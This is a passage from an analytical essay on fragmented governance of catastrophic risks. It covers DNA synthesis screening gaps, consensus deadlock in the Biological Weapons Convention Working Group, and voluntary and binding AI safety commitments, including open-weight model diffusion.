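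The number of yearly declarations submitted under the BWC has risen, though from a low level. By late November 2022, the support unit had received a record 95 for that year, according to the reporting service CBW Events (2022). The total was 72 in the best year Cerutti counted. Nearly half of the parties had still not submitted a declaration for 2022.

### Who has to screen DNA orders

The main failure for DNA orders is a coverage gap. The BWC and Resolution 1540 require governments, in general terms, to prevent misuse, but neither mentions screening DNA orders. At the start of 2026, no law in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union required every supplier to screen every order.

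| Who | Position at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Members of the industry consortium | Have promised to screen; the consortium estimates that they have about 80 per cent of world capacity |
| Other suppliers | Free to decide, unless local law or a customer requires screening |
| Researchers with US federal funding | A 2024 White House framework told them to buy from suppliers that screen, but an order of May 2025 called for its revision or replacement |
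| Suppliers in Britain | Government guidance since October 2024, which is voluntary |
| Suppliers to the European Union | No general duty yet; the European Commission proposed one in its Biotech Act of December 2025 |

The American framework put pressure on suppliers through their buyers, because a supplier that wanted federally funded customers had to screen. This is a small version of the California effect. But a private buyer without federal funding could still use a supplier that did not screen. The May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and the deadline passed without a new version.

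Even when a consortium has 80 per cent of capacity, the other 20 per cent matters most to an attacker. Someone who needs only a single order can place it with a small supplier.

Suppliers that promise to screen orders can also fail to catch dangerous ones. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. At that rate, an attacker would hardly need to search for a lax company. A law that extended the same screening to every supplier would have closed the coverage gap but left most of the danger. The law would also need to set a standard for the screening and require tests of it, like those the Paraphrase Project later ran on suppliers' software.

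### One forum and 190 vetoes

If fragmentation were the main cause of weak standards, a universal forum should produce stronger ones. The BWC's Working Group is a good test of this because all 190 parties can take part and it deals with most of the treaty's known weaknesses at once.

The parties created the group at their review conference in late 2022, when political conditions were poor. That October Russia had formally complained to the Security Council about biological laboratories in Ukraine, as UNODA records, and the Council had declined to adopt the resolution Russia wanted. Even so, the conference put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. It gave the group seven topics and 60 working days over four years, and asked for recommendations on two new mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to support peaceful cooperation. It also required the group to "conduct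 its work by consensus" (CBW Events, 2024).

By December 2024 the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, planned to set up the two mechanisms first. A special conference would adopt them in 2025, and talks on harder subjects such as verification would continue. On the evening of 12 December, Russia halted the consultations, according to CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024). Russia read the 2022 decision to mean that the group had to finish every topic before any mechanism could start. The Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference disagreed. UNODA's official account records only that "One State party objected".

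CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) reports that Meyer told the group the next day that mechanisms delayed in this way would at best be "born old". Nearly 40 delegations spoke, many expressing regret. Britain and the United States confirmed that they would convene a special conference if a majority asked for one, but that conference would have faced the same question of how to make decisions. BWC rules allow a vote, but the parties have never held one, partly because each fears losing the next one.

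Russia did not present itself as an opponent of a stronger treaty. In a statement that month, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) supported a scientific advisory committee and wanted states to declare their military biological activities abroad. A government can have an honest reason to insist on a package, since it loses its bargaining power once others have what they want, but the effect on the timetable was the same whatever Russia's motive.

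The group then drafted a single report on all seven topics.

| Session | Result | Share of the draft agreed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | No final report | About half, formally |
| February 2026 | Procedural report only | 75%, formally or informally |
| August 2026 | Procedural report only | 93.5%, formally or informally |

These shares come from three CBW Events reports by Richard Guthrie: *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) and *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The shares overstate how close the talks are to success. Agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and in February Meyer warned that the remaining parts might be the hardest. Delegates still disagreed about whether verification measures must be legally binding and whether the yearly meeting of parties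 may take decisions.

One sentence from the August session shows how consensus weakens a text. The parties disagreed over how strongly to support the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. An earlier draft would have had the parties "endorse" the guidelines, but by August the verb was "acknowledge". Iran suggested "take note". The United States wanted to delete the sentence, and China replied that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go. Guthrie (2025) points out that the United States had favoured endorsing the same guidelines in 2022.

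Guthrie thinks a few delegations are holding up the rest, and names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. But in the August talks other governments were blocking too. The United States opposed letting donors outside the treaty's membership, such as the European Union, contribute to a fund for cooperation projects, while every other country that spoke wanted more donors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) confirms that exporting and importing states also remained divided over transfer controls. Because a different country can be the most reluctant on each paragraph, the final text may be weaker than any single government would have written.

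Consensus is harder to reach when more governments are involved. If each of 190 governments were 99 per cent likely to accept a proposal, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15 per cent. This calculation is only illustrative, because real governments bargain, follow their allies and give way at the last minute. But it shows that under a consensus rule, reaching agreement is itself a weakest-link problem, since a single government can block it.

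The single forum did not remove the drawbacks of fragmentation either. In August Meyer divided the remaining disputes among seven clusters, and five closed groups were soon working in parallel. Some delegations had only one person available and could not follow all five. Small countries face the same disadvantage when an issue is spread over several organisations.

The finished report would set up the two mechanisms and a further working group to discuss verification. Unlike the protocol rejected in 2001, it would not provide for inspections. The current working group will hold its last session on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, and will report to a review conference in 2027. Meyer wants that conference to put the decisions into effect immediately, because the next one is not due until 2032.

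Consensus can produce strong rules. Governments negotiated the chemical weapons treaty by consensus in the Conference on Disarmament, which then had about 40 members, and the treaty's inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. The main powers wanted those inspections, and far fewer delegations had to agree on the text. Consensus weakens an agreement when an important participant wants less than the others, which is more likely when there are more participants.

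The talks on autonomous weapons, which also proceed by consensus, are a second example. The UN Secretary-General had wanted countries to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but the November conference agreed only on two more years of drafting. Anews reports that procedural disagreements also stopped the conference from reviewing how well members were carrying out the existing treaty.

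Some delegates to the Working Group have begun to talk privately about another forum. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as an obvious choice, since its subject would cover investigations of alleged attacks and scientific advice for those investigations. It also has no clause on peaceful cooperation, so negotiators would not have to balance one mechanism against another. But the protocol bans only the use of chemical and biological weapons, so states that moved there might get better investigations of attacks and still have no way to check each other's laboratories.

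### Promises between competing AI developers

The AI industry has come closer to the race in the payoff table, although the players are mostly companies. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

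The old promise committed Anthropic to strict behaviour whatever its competitors did, which in the table earns the lowest payoff when the other side is lax. The new version is therefore easier to believe. But when two developers are close together, neither has a significant lead, so neither would pause if both followed the same policy. The promise would have the least effect when the race was closest. The new framework does add published roadmaps and risk reports, so outsiders may learn more about dangers that the company no longer promises to stop for.

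This change is evidence of competitive pressure and of how weakly voluntary promises bind a company once they become hard to keep. It is weaker evidence about fragmentation, because a single global voluntary code would have left Anthropic equally free to change its mind.

Some companies declined to sign a voluntary European code even though it was linked to a binding law. The European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, and developers could sign it to show that they met the AI Act. The signatories listed that August included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but none of the major Chinese developers. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

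A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act. If Meta offers a covered model in Europe, it has the same legal duties as signatories and must show in some other way that it meets them. The refusals therefore did not open a coverage gap, but they did limit the code as a common standard, because regulators now have to judge some companies by different evidence.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 involved few forums and few participants. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*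 (September 2026).

Six companies and one government were able to agree on outside auditors, which California's frontier AI law does not require. They may have been able to agree because breaking the accord has milder consequences than breaking the law. A small group can agree to more commitments than a legislature enacts without setting a stronger standard.

### Binding laws and the models outside them

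The binding American rules came from individual states. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty for as long as the promise stays in the framework. The penalty is small, since a developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of that. But the duty applies to every large developer the law covers, so no competitor can gain an advantage by openly ignoring its own framework.

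New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, which fits the California effect. But the amendments also dropped a stricter rule that New York's legislators had originally voted for, which barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies usually want one set of rules and care less about which one it is, so a common standard can settle at a lower level than the strictest state had chosen.

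Some developers have since asked for rules that would bind everyone. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI did so on 9 September. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators. The other two proposals need competitors and governments to take part.

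These appeals make sense for a company in the first payoff table, because it gets 3 if everyone is strict but cannot reach that result alone. They also suit large companies because a national law could replace stricter state laws, and because an established developer can afford compliance costs that would burden a new one. The companies' positions on penalties, and on whether states may go further than a national rule, will be better evidence of their intentions than the appeals.

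Even a strict national law would not cover everyone who can run a powerful model, because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own machines. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that these models were about three months behind the best ones on average (*Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, October 2025).

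They were still behind a year later. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) gives the Chinese company's own figure of 46.3 for its new open-weight model. A difference in points does not translate directly into months, and a general index may not track the abilities that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network.

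Downloadable models are the strongest AI example for critics of fragmentation. A developer in one country can release a model to users everywhere, so the rules of the most permissive country with a capable developer affect all the others. The California effect offers limited help, because a developer who gives a model away has fewer sales to lose. A global rule could cover such a release only if China and the United States both accepted it, and it could not affect copies people had already made.

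Until then, rules for the leading closed models mainly delay general access to a dangerous ability. If the lag is about three months, governments and companies have roughly that long to repair vulnerable software or tighten DNA screening before people the rules don't cover can use the same ability.
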